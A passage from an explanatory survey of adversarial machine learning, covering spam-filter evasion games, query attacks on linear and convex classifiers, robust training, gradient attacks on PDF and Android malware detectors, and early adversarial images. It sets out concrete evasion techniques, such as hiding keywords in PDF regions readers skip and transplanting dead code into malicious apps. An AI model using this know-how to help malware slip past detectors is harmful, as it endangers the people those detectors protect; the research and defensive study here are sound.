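*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats the problem as a game between the filter's operator and a spammer. The operator gains or loses a stated amount for each correct or wrong label. The spammer gains a stated amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some for each change. The spammer therefore alters a message only if the gain from delivering it exceeds the smallest loss needed to disguise it.

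A game theorist would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues rejected this because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features that computing an equilibrium is generally hopeless, and because an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays perfectly. They instead worked out three moves: the operator trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer makes the best attack on it, and the operator makes the best reply to that attack.

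To compute the spammer's move, they rounded the word weights to whole steps. A program can then build a table of the cheapest way to achieve each total fall in score, first with one feature, then with two, and so on. The rounding makes the answer approximate, but finer steps bring it as close to the optimum as desired.

The operator's reply corrects one quantity in naive Bayes, the probability of seeing a given message x′ if it is spam:

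P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The message with all four words from the example scores −0.1, so the original filter passes it. It is also the easiest disguise for a message with only "prize" and "free". The new filter therefore adds the probability of that undisguised message to its estimate, and labels the four-word message as spam if the undisguised one is common enough.

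Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, or add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a thesaurus. These are the numbers of spam messages that got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than passing a spam message:

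| Spammer's changes | Original filter | Anticipating filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It blocked none in the first two attacks and one in the third, while the original filter blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers are unlikely to send unaltered spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

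The result depends heavily on the spammer behaving as predicted. In the added-words attack, every message that the original filter blocked had an affordable disguise. If the spammer sends one of these messages undisguised, the anticipating filter uses the formula above to give it a spam probability of zero and lets it through. A spammer who adds several more good words than necessary also escapes. The cheapest disguise contains no unnecessary words, so the padded message is not the cheapest disguise of any message, and the filter falls back on the original naive Bayes verdict. The experiment tested neither kind of spammer. It gave both players complete knowledge of each other's costs and gave the spammer the original filter's weights.

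Dalvi and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. The spammer kept modelling the current filter as naive Bayes, learning the model from the filter's outputs. When the spammer attacked by adding words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Good words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam and lost their value, so the spammer dropped them in the next. They then became rare in spam again and regained their value.

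### Finding the cheapest change without seeing the weights

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and replaced it with queries. Their attacker knows the features and the cost of changing each one. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any further input and see its label. The task, which they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), is to find an input that passes at the lowest possible cost. They call this lowest cost the minimal adversarial cost:

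MAC = min of a(x) over all x that the classifier labels legitimate

A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds such an input in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. It is ACRE k-learnable if an algorithm can always get within a factor k of the minimum. The attacker needs to learn only enough of the decision boundary to find one such input.

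Some classifiers do not meet the definition. For example, a classifier might pass only two inputs, one that the attacker already has and one that the attacker would much prefer. It blocks all others, so the attacker can find the second only by trying inputs one after another, and the number of possible inputs doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature.

Linear classifiers with continuous features are much easier to attack. The algorithm has four steps:

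1. Use FindWitness, as in the good-word attacks, to find a single feature that flips the label. That feature must have a non-zero weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so call the size of this weight 1.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search, halving the interval each time, to reach the decision boundary. Then move the feature by one unit, so that the score is about 1 away from the threshold.
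3. From there, change each other feature alone, in growing steps, until the label flips, and use binary search to find the exact distance t. The size of that feature's weight is 1/t. If a change of 0.25 flips the label, the weight is 4.
4. Return to the original malicious input and change only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost, until the input passes.

By making the searches finer, the attacker can bring the cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any chosen ε, but a smaller ε requires more queries.

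This method fails for words because a word is either present or absent, so there is no distance to measure. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even finding out whether a word ever affects the label can be computationally hard. A word with a tiny weight affects the label only if some combination of the other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a known hard problem.

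They avoided this problem by not learning the weights. Their algorithm starts from the passing message and lists all its differences from the spam the attacker wants to send. It undoes any difference it can without the message being blocked, and replaces any two differences with one new one whenever the result still passes. It stops when neither step works. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass.

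The proof is short if we assume that the algorithm's changes don't overlap with those in the cheapest disguise. Let u be the fall in score that the attacker needs, and suppose the cheapest disguise uses m changes. At least one of them must lower the score by u/m or more. Now suppose the algorithm stopped with more than 2m changes. Undoing any one of them would leave a total fall of less than u, or the algorithm would have undone it. The remaining changes include m separate pairs, so at least one pair lowers the score by less than u/m. The algorithm could have swapped that pair for the change that lowers the score by at least u/m, so it would not have stopped. The full proof takes extra steps to handle changes common to both sets.

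Lowd and Meek tried a faster version with the same guarantee on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives medians, for runs that found a place to start:

| Words the attacker could use | Naive Bayes: changes (queries) | Logistic regression: changes (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 (261,000) | 10 (119,000) |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 (25,000) | 12 (10,000) |
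| 1,000 random words | 31 (23,000) | 12 (9,000) |

In every row the median cost was within 17% of the true minimum, and no run exceeded it by more than 50%, well inside the guaranteed factor of two. Shrinking the word list cut the queries by about nine-tenths and added only a few changes. Still, 9,000 queries is a lot of test mail to disguise one message, and the worst run against naive Bayes took 6.5 million. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change its label. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually fix this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

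### Classifiers with one convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier splits the inputs into two convex regions. Many anomaly detectors have only one convex region, such as a sphere around normal network traffic, and flag everything outside it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) extended the query attack to every classifier for which at least one of the two regions is convex.

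When the blocked region is convex and the cost is a weighted ℓ1 norm, the attack is simple. The attacker picks a cost C. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around the original input. With D features, this body has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature as far as C allows. If the classifier blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked region is convex, so no evasion costs C or less. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. Each round of queries either raises the lower bound on the minimum cost or lowers the upper bound. With 100 features, a minimum known to lie between 1 and 1,000, and a tolerance of 10%, seven rounds of at most 200 queries are enough. A refined version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method even on linear classifiers.

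Checking corners does not work when the passing region is the convex one, because the diamond can touch that region along a face. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised search that samples the passing region and repeatedly cuts away the part that would require larger changes. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is efficient in theory, but D⁵ is ten billion with 100 features.

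Neither attack reconstructs the boundary, which would take exponentially many queries for a general convex region. Nelson and colleagues thus showed that a classifier can be easy to evade even when its boundary is too complicated to reconstruct.

The method has two limits. One concerns the measure of cost. If the blocked region is convex and the cost is the straight-line ℓ2 distance, the set of inputs within a given cost is a ball, and a few blocked points on its surface leave large bulges between them unchecked. Nelson and colleagues proved that the worst case then requires at least

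[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For 100 features this is about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of two, and more than 10³⁷ to get within 10%.

The other limit is that the approach needs one of the two regions to be convex. In a general nonlinear classifier neither region is, and inputs that pass can lie between corners that the classifier blocks. A round of blocked queries then rules out only the points the attacker tried. Nelson and colleagues left open whether their approach could work on nonlinear support vector machines, a popular type of classifier at the time. They also assumed that the attacker could query any list of feature values, but a real attacker has to produce an email or file with those values.

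### Training for missing features and evener weights

Defenders tried to raise the minimum cost by changing how they trained the weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier to withstand the loss of any K features from each input. They started from the linear support vector machine, which chooses weights that put each training example not just on the right side of the boundary but some way beyond it. Write y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The machine's loss on one example, called the hinge loss, is

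h(x) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

which is zero once the example is far enough on the right side. Setting feature j to zero removes its contribution y·w_j·x_j. The most harmful deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions, and training minimises the hinge loss that remains after it. In the four-word filter with K = 1, the opponent would delete "prize" from the spam message and lower its score from 1.9 to 0.4. Training against such deletions discourages relying on any one word.

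They compared this with an ordinary support vector machine on pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart. They trained both classifiers on only 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. Both classifiers' error rose with deletion, but the new one's rose more slowly. On a public spam collection with 57 features, the new classifier made fewer errors even before any deletion. On mail from one author's inbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 features were deleted, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

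The tests deleted features at random, so these results show robustness to random damage but not to an opponent who chooses the most damaging deletions. Deletion also does not model good-word attacks, in which the spammer adds words and so changes features from zero to one.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, addressed uneven weights more directly, by reweighting the features. The reason for wanting even weights is arithmetic. Take two filters with ten words each, whose weights add up to 10 in absolute size. In one, every weight is 1. In the other, one weight is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5. To lower a score by 4.5, a spammer may have to change five words in the first filter but only one in the second. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) measures evenness as

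E = (sum of absolute weights) / (d × largest absolute weight)

which is 1 for the first filter and 0.18 for the second. The Hotmail logistic regression filter, with its few very large weights, was a real case of the second kind. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) sought robustness by combining many linear classifiers, each trained on a random sample of the messages or a random subset of the features. One unusually large weight then counts for less in the combination.

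### Why regularisation is a kind of robust training

Support vector machines were already trained in a way that keeps weights small, by minimising the total hinge loss plus a penalty c‖w‖ on the size of the weights. People had mainly justified this penalty, called regularisation, as a way to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the penalty exactly equals the damage an opponent could do.

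Suppose an opponent can shift each training example xᵢ by some δᵢ, with a total budget Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c shared among all the examples. The proof needs the dual norm, defined as the most that a shift of size 1 can change a linear score:

‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Shifting example i changes its score by at most ‖w‖*‖δᵢ‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most that much. Over all the examples the rise is at most ‖w‖* Σ‖δᵢ‖, which is no more than c‖w‖*. The opponent can also achieve this maximum. If no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, then whatever the weights, at least one example is on the wrong side and has a positive hinge loss. Spending the whole budget on that example, in the worst direction, raises its loss by exactly c‖w‖*. Therefore

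max over the opponent's shifts of Σ h(xᵢ − δᵢ) = Σ h(xᵢ) + c‖w‖*

and training against the opponent is the same as ordinary training with the penalty c‖w‖*.

The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. For weights (3, −1), an opponent with an ℓ1 limit of 1 does best by changing only the first feature, which moves the score by 3, the largest absolute weight. An opponent with an ℓ∞ limit of 1 can change both features by 1 and move the score by 4, the sum of the absolute weights. To resist spammers who change a few words, the operator should therefore penalise the largest absolute weight, which tends to even out the weights, as Kolcz and Teo wanted. Later experiments in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* support this. A support vector machine with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly when attackers changed few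 features, while the standard ℓ2 version was among the better ones when attackers changed many features slightly.

The shared budget makes the theorem weaker as a security guarantee than it sounds. A spammer doesn't divide one budget among all the messages in a collection, but can alter every message by up to some amount ε. The worst-case loss on each example is then

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)

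with the penalty inside the maximum, and adding these up does not generally give the usual regularised objective. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic, since they let the opponent disturb all the data at once, and for measurement noise that is fair. Against spam it is the realistic case. It also remains easy to compute for a linear classifier, unlike the same worst case for the deep networks that researchers trained in this way in 2017.

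Xu and colleagues extended the result to support vector machines with kernels, whose boundaries are linear in a transformed set of features but can be curved in the original ones. The opponent's budget then applies to the transformed features. With some common kernels, a boundary can always separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty is then only an upper limit on the damage.

### Linear fragility by 2012

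For a linear classifier, the dual norm also gives the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary from a blocked input:

smallest change = g(x) / ‖w‖*

For a message that scores 4.5 in the two ten-word filters, and with features that can take any value, this gives:

| Norm of the change | All weights equal to 1 | One weight of 5.5, nine of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| ℓ2 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
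| ℓ∞ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Evening out the weights makes an ℓ1 attack require more than five times as much total change, but it does nothing against an attacker who shifts every feature slightly, because the absolute weights still add up to 10. By 2012, anyone with a linear classifier's weights could calculate the smallest change that would evade it, and an attacker without them could often get close to that change by querying the classifier. Training could increase the amount of a given kind of change needed for evasion, but it could not make evasion impossible while the attacker could freely alter features that carried weight.

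The defences were supported by much less evidence than the attacks. Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter against the spammer it was built for, and Globerson and Roweis tested theirs against random changes. Nonlinear classifiers were mostly unexplored. Nelson and colleagues' exponential lower bounds on queries do not show that such classifiers are safer, because the bounds apply to the worst case and to an attacker who sees only labels. An attacker with a copy of the model, or a good imitation of it, can calculate without any queries which changes lower the score.

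## Gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors, 2013–2014

An attacker who has a copy of a nonlinear classifier can change an input step by step to lower its score, but in 2013 few people knew how well this would work. A nonlinear score can level off or start rising before it reaches the threshold, whereas a linear score falls at a constant rate. One large experiment on PDF files that year suggested that nonlinearity gave real protection. Attackers were using PDFs to run harmful code on the computers of people who opened them.

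### A detector that withstood imitation

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presents a detector that classifies a PDF file by how its parts fit together, not by what they contain. The parts form a tree, and each feature records whether the file has a certain path through that tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, means that a JavaScript program runs when someone opens the file, which is typical of malware. Paths such as /Metadata are more common in harmless files, because malware authors keep their files small. Šrndić and Laskov used the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Their best classifier, a support vector machine with a nonlinear (RBF) kernel, missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

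They then attacked their own detector, assuming an attacker who knows the model but can only add content. They fooled a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, by adding one path to a real malicious file. Against the support vector machines they used mimicry, copying all the paths from the harmless file that the classifier was most confident about into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. This cut the accuracy of a linear machine to about 50%. The RBF machine missed 28 of the files before the attack and 30 after it. The paper gives the success rate as 0.025%, though two extra misses in 5,000 is 0.04%.

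Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation for this. They thought the RBF machine's nonlinear transformation hid from the attacker which features it used, and they suggested that classifiers that are easy to interpret are also easy to evade. They called their attack the strongest conceivable mimicry, but it tried only one disguise, the same for every malicious file, and did not use the slope of the score to look for a better one.

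### Kernels and their gradients

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain how a support vector machine uses it. Training gives each example xᵢ a weight αᵢ, which is zero for every example well on the right side of the boundary. The examples that keep a weight are the support vectors, and the score of a new input is a weighted vote among them:

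g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. If the kernel is the ordinary product x·xᵢ, the score is linear. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel is

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

with distance measured in the ℓ2 norm. It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster, so each support vector affects only its near surroundings. The decision boundary can then curve around separate groups of examples.

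None of this prevents an attacker from computing a gradient. For the linear score the gradient is w, and for a network with one hidden layer it is the chain-rule formula given earlier. For the RBF machine it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

When an attacker moves a sample against this gradient, each malicious support vector pushes the sample away and each legitimate one pulls it closer. Both effects weaken with distance.

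### Descending within a budget

Biggio and colleagues turned these gradients into a general attack in 2013. Earlier evasion methods had covered only linear classifiers and those with one convex region. The new attack needed only a score with a gradient, and it minimised that score within a distance d_max of the original file x⁰:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
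2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, project it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the objective stops falling by a worthwhile amount.

Keyword counts can change only by whole numbers, so the attacker chooses the permitted change that best matches the direction of descent and still lowers the objective.

The loop can go wrong, as a made-up case with one feature shows. Put a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 3, give both a weight of 1 and set b = 0. Inputs below 1.5 then score as malicious. The attacker's file is at −1, so the push from the malicious support vector and the pull from the legitimate one are in opposite directions. The slope of the score there is

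g′(−1) = 2γ(e^(−γ) − 4e^(−16γ))

With γ = 0.05 the slope is −0.085, so descent moves the file to the right, past 0 and across the boundary. With γ = 0.5 the slope is +0.61, so descent moves it to the left, where the score approaches zero but never goes below it. The file becomes less like the known malware without coming to resemble a legitimate file.

Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term that rewards the attacker for being near legitimate files:

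minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum over n legitimate files estimates how densely they occupy the region around x. The constant h sets how far each file's influence extends, and λ sets the term's weight. In the one-feature case with γ = 0.5, setting both h and λ to 10 adds a slope of −0.67 at the starting point. This outweighs the +0.61, so the attack moves toward the legitimate side.

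The density term also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate, because the surrogate and its target may disagree far from any training data, where training doesn't constrain the score. The drawback is that the attack takes a less direct route, so the attacker has to change more in cases where plain descent would have succeeded anyway.

### A 3 changed into a 7

To illustrate the attack, Biggio and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. They trained the classifier on 100 digits and allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. Adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits.

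The target was a support vector machine with a linear kernel. Against a linear model, the attack amounts to changing the pixels with the largest weights. Biggio and Roli later described the target as nonlinear in *Wild Patterns*, which makes the demonstration sound stronger than it was. The error matters to the argument over who discovered adversarial examples. The evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF experiment.

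### Adding keywords to PDF files

In that experiment the features were keyword counts, which the attacker could only raise. The PDF format makes adding keywords easy, because anyone can append a new version of a document to the existing file. The budget d_max was therefore the number of keywords added, which ranged from 0 to 50.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split the files at random into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. Each training half yielded about 100 keywords. They set every classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5%, or only one or two of the about 250 legitimate files in a test half.

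Without the density term, the attack got nearly every malicious file past the linear machines after adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly the machines were regularised. Since a linear machine's gradient never changes, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, which in most cases was /Linearized. The false negative rate of the RBF machines rose more gradually as the budget grew. Including the density term raised the false negative rate considerably for the RBF machine with γ = 1, but slowed the attack on the linear machines.

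These results show that a nonlinear kernel is not enough to protect a PDF detector from an attacker who follows the gradient. They do not directly contradict the near-immunity that Šrndić and Laskov had measured, because the features, data and kernel settings differed.

Biggio and colleagues repeated the attacks using surrogate classifiers trained on 100 files labelled by the target. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. The test favoured the attacker, though, because the 100 files came from the same collection of 1,000 as the target's training data. A real attacker would have to find files that resemble the defender's.

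Biggio and colleagues suggested making classifiers enclose the legitimate files more tightly. Far from every support vector, the score of an RBF machine is just its bias term, b. If b is negative, an attacker can evade detection by making a file unlike anything in the training data. A positive b makes the classifier treat such files as malicious, so the attacker has to imitate legitimate files, which may be impossible for a file that must still contain an exploit. Biggio and colleagues expected the tighter enclosure to produce more false positives, since some legitimate files are unusual too.

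### Why the neural networks looked robust

The networks with one hidden layer seemed much safer than either type of support vector machine. Plain gradient descent stopped after a few steps on most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions, where the score hardly changes with any feature.

The S-shaped curve at the network's output produces such regions. Suppose the weighted sum going into the curve is 10 for some malicious file, and a step of the attack lowers it to 9. The score falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, whereas lowering the sum from 1 to 0 would reduce the score from 0.73 to 0.5. The attack scales every gradient to length 1, so a gentle slope doesn't shorten its steps, but it still stops when a step brings too little improvement.

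Adding the density term allowed the attack to make progress again, and the networks' false negative rate rose sharply. The attacker could also have minimised the weighted sum instead of the final score. Both give the same labels, and the sum does not flatten out at the output, though flat hidden units could still have slowed the search. The networks had therefore seemed robust largely because of the search method. This was an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking.

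Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, examined the same problem in RBF machines by varying γ. They trained machines to separate pairs of digits and gave plain gradient descent 30 steps to change the label. These are the success rates for 3s and 4s from MNIST:

| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3 labelled as 4 | 4 labelled as 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
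| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed, while the attack went from always succeeding to almost always failing. The mechanism is the same as in the one-feature example, where descent changes direction at γ = (ln 4)/15, or about 0.09. Against linear machines, the attack always succeeded. Han and Rubinstein could also predict the outcome without running an attack. Success rates were high when most support vectors had one of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ, and low when few did.

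They concluded that a well-chosen γ makes a classifier more robust to gradient descent, which is true as far as it goes. Their own second attack shows how little that may be worth. With ten digits the machine computes a score for each digit. Plain descent lowers the score f₁ of the current label and ignores the others, so it can lower a rival's score f₂ at the same time and never change the order. The new attack lowers the quotient f₁/f₂, which means moving in the direction

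f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁

If the current class's score f₁ is 0.6 and the rival's score f₂ is 0.1, raising f₂ counts six times as much as lowering f₁. On ten-digit machines with γ = 0.5, the quotient attack succeeded every time, compared with about 24% for plain descent, and its changes were about the same size on average. Plain descent had therefore failed to find misclassified images that were close to the originals.

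The quotient attack works less well when f₂ is negative, because the formula then raises the current label's score as well as the rival's. This happened on USPS, a collection of digits from envelopes, where the success rate rose only from 38% to 71%. With just two classes, one score is the negative of the other, so the quotient is always −1 and cannot be lowered. Han and Rubinstein therefore had no second attack to run on the machines in the table. The 5.3% and 1.6% are success rates for plain descent, and a better attack might succeed much more often.

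### An attack on a deployed detector

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tried the gradient attack on PDFrate, an online service they did not control that scored any PDF file a visitor uploaded. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, and the score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". This score changes only in jumps, so it has no gradient for the attack to follow.

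PDFrate's designers had publicly described 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of these freely and only increase another 33. They trained an RBF support vector machine as a surrogate, ran Biggio and colleagues' attack on it with the density term, converted the results into PDF files and uploaded them to PDFrate. They also tried a mimicry attack that needed no gradient. For each malicious file, they copied the changeable features of 30 legitimate files in turn and submitted the version that scored lowest on a classifier of their own.

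Both attacks started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training. All but three of these originally scored 100%.

| What the attacker had besides the features | Attack | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Mimicry | 42% |
| Nothing | Gradient | 34% |
| Type of classifier | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Gradient | 29% |
| Training data and type of classifier | Mimicry | 28% |

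PDFrate let its users choose what score counted as malicious. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except the first. A cautious user could have caught more of them by setting a lower threshold, but would also have had more false alarms.

Knowing the features helped the attacker much more than anything else. Without PDFrate's training data, Šrndić and Laskov trained the surrogate on files they had collected themselves. It labelled only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly and classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before any attack. Yet files designed to fool it brought PDFrate's median score down to 34%. The density term probably explains much of this drop, because it moves a file towards legitimate ones even where the surrogate's score is wrong.

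PDFrate's designers had proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked when the simulated attack matched the real one. When they trained the random forest on one type of attack and tested it against another, it detected fewer than 10% of the altered files.

### From altered features to a working file

Gradient descent produces a list of numbers, which a malware author must then turn into a file. Biggio and colleagues thought it straightforward to edit a PDF until its keyword counts matched the list. To attack PDFrate, Šrndić and Laskov put their additions in a part of the file that PDF readers skip. A PDF reader starts at the end of a file, where a short trailer gives the position of a table of contents, and jumps straight to that table, skipping anything between the two. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end, so it also counted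 keywords in that gap. Inserting "obj obj" there raised the count of the keyword "obj" by two and changed nothing for the reader. They confirmed with a separate analysis service, Wepawet, that all the altered files were still malicious. They admitted that a defender who knew about the gap could easily spot the additions.

Even so, the files did not have the features that the attack had computed. In one example, the computed file size was −426,760 bytes, while the finished file had 26,782. The computed author's name had a length of 0 but contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, and the name in the file was 11 characters long. The file also still contained three JavaScript keywords that should have disappeared. It was nevertheless close enough to the target to evade detection.

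This mismatch sometimes protects the defender. PDFrate's designers had tested an attack that gave the most important features random values typical of legitimate files. The attack severely impaired PDFrate when Šrndić and Laskov altered the feature lists directly. It had little effect when they built actual files, because they could change only five of the ten most important features and each change also altered other features.

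Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a general account of the difficulty. Let φ be the program that turns a file z into its features x. The attacker computes a change δ and wants a file with features x + δ, but can seldom run φ backwards. A real edit produces

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects, such as the extra code that an added function needs in order to run. These don't follow the gradient and may raise or lower the score. The edited file must also meet four conditions:

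- The attacker can make the edits automatically.
- The file still does what it did before.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives routine clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real files can exist only if one exists on the features. An attack on the features guarantees one on real files if the attacker can make every permitted feature change in a real file. This is roughly true for images, whose features are the pixels themselves, but not for programs.

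They tested their account on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that uses a linear support vector machine, and on Sec-SVM, a version with more even weights. They collected pieces of code from harmless apps, each carrying a feature that lowers the detector's malware score, and measured each piece's side effects in advance. They then transplanted the most useful pieces into malicious apps. They put this code behind a condition that is always false but hard for an analysis tool to prove false, so the code never ran and was hard to remove as dead code.

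Excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed, every altered malicious app evaded the detector it was meant for. Most insertions took less than 100 seconds. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading the original detector, but the altered apps were similar in size and other statistics. More even weights increase the number of features an attacker must change, but that number is a poor measure of effort because one transplanted piece brings many features with it. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious test apps than the ordinary support vector machine did, 4,108 compared with 5,330.

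One possible remedy is a classifier whose score never falls when someone adds content, so padding a program would never help an attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for such monotonic classifiers because an attacker can change almost any feature of an unexecuted program by adding useless sections or system calls. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware produced many false positives and lost an average of 13% in detection rate. They also wondered whether an attacker could evade such a detector by starting from a harmless app and adding as little malicious code as possible.

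By 2025 researchers were testing the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition with one track for each. In the first, the attacker changes up to 100 entries in a list of as many as 1,461,078 features. In the second, the attacker edits real apps without knowing the model or its features.

Attacks on real files also affect systems far larger than PDFrate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that Gmail's malware classifier depends in part on a single neural network, which an attacker can fool by changing a few bytes of a file. The attack relies on transferability, so the attacker can prepare the file on another model. A fairly simple defence made the classifier 75% more robust, even against an attacker with enough computing power to train more models exactly the same way as the original.

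## The discovery of adversarial images for deep networks, 2013

Biggio and colleagues built their gradient attack to get malware past a detector. A few months later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at a very similar attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), while studying how deep networks represent images.

### Two questions about representation

Szegedy and colleagues first examined how hidden units are interpreted. Researchers commonly interpreted a unit by collecting the images that gave it the highest output. If these all showed white flowers, they took the unit to detect white flowers. Szegedy's team did the same with random mixtures of all the units in a layer, and the top images looked just as coherent. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's outputs taken together. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties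 of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, thought both the old claim and the new one were weak, because people readily find themes in random collections.

The second question was how a network behaves on inputs very close to an image. Older methods such as kernel machines rest on the assumption that inputs very close to a training example share its label, and deep networks seemed likely to behave the same way. To see which characteristics of an image affected a network's label, the group looked for the smallest change that would switch it. The group expected the background or the object's structure to change, according to Biggio and Roli, but the changes it found were almost invisible.

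### Searching for the smallest change

For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that the experimenter chooses, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

where f gives the network's label and r is the change. The first condition is awkward for an optimiser. A label either is l or isn't, so it gives no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that falls smoothly as the network comes to favour l:

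minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l) subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The constant c sets how much the length of the change counts relative to the loss. Suppose a model has one feature, and a change of r gives the wrong label a score of 4r − 2, so the label flips at r = 0.5. Let the loss be ln(1 + e^(2 − 4r)). With c = 3, the best r is 0.23, which is too small to flip the label. With c = 1, the best r is 0.77, which flips the label but is larger than necessary. With c = 1.9, the best r is 0.53, which is just enough to flip it. The right c is the largest one that still flips the label, here just under 2, and the experimenter finds it by trying values between one that fails and one that works.

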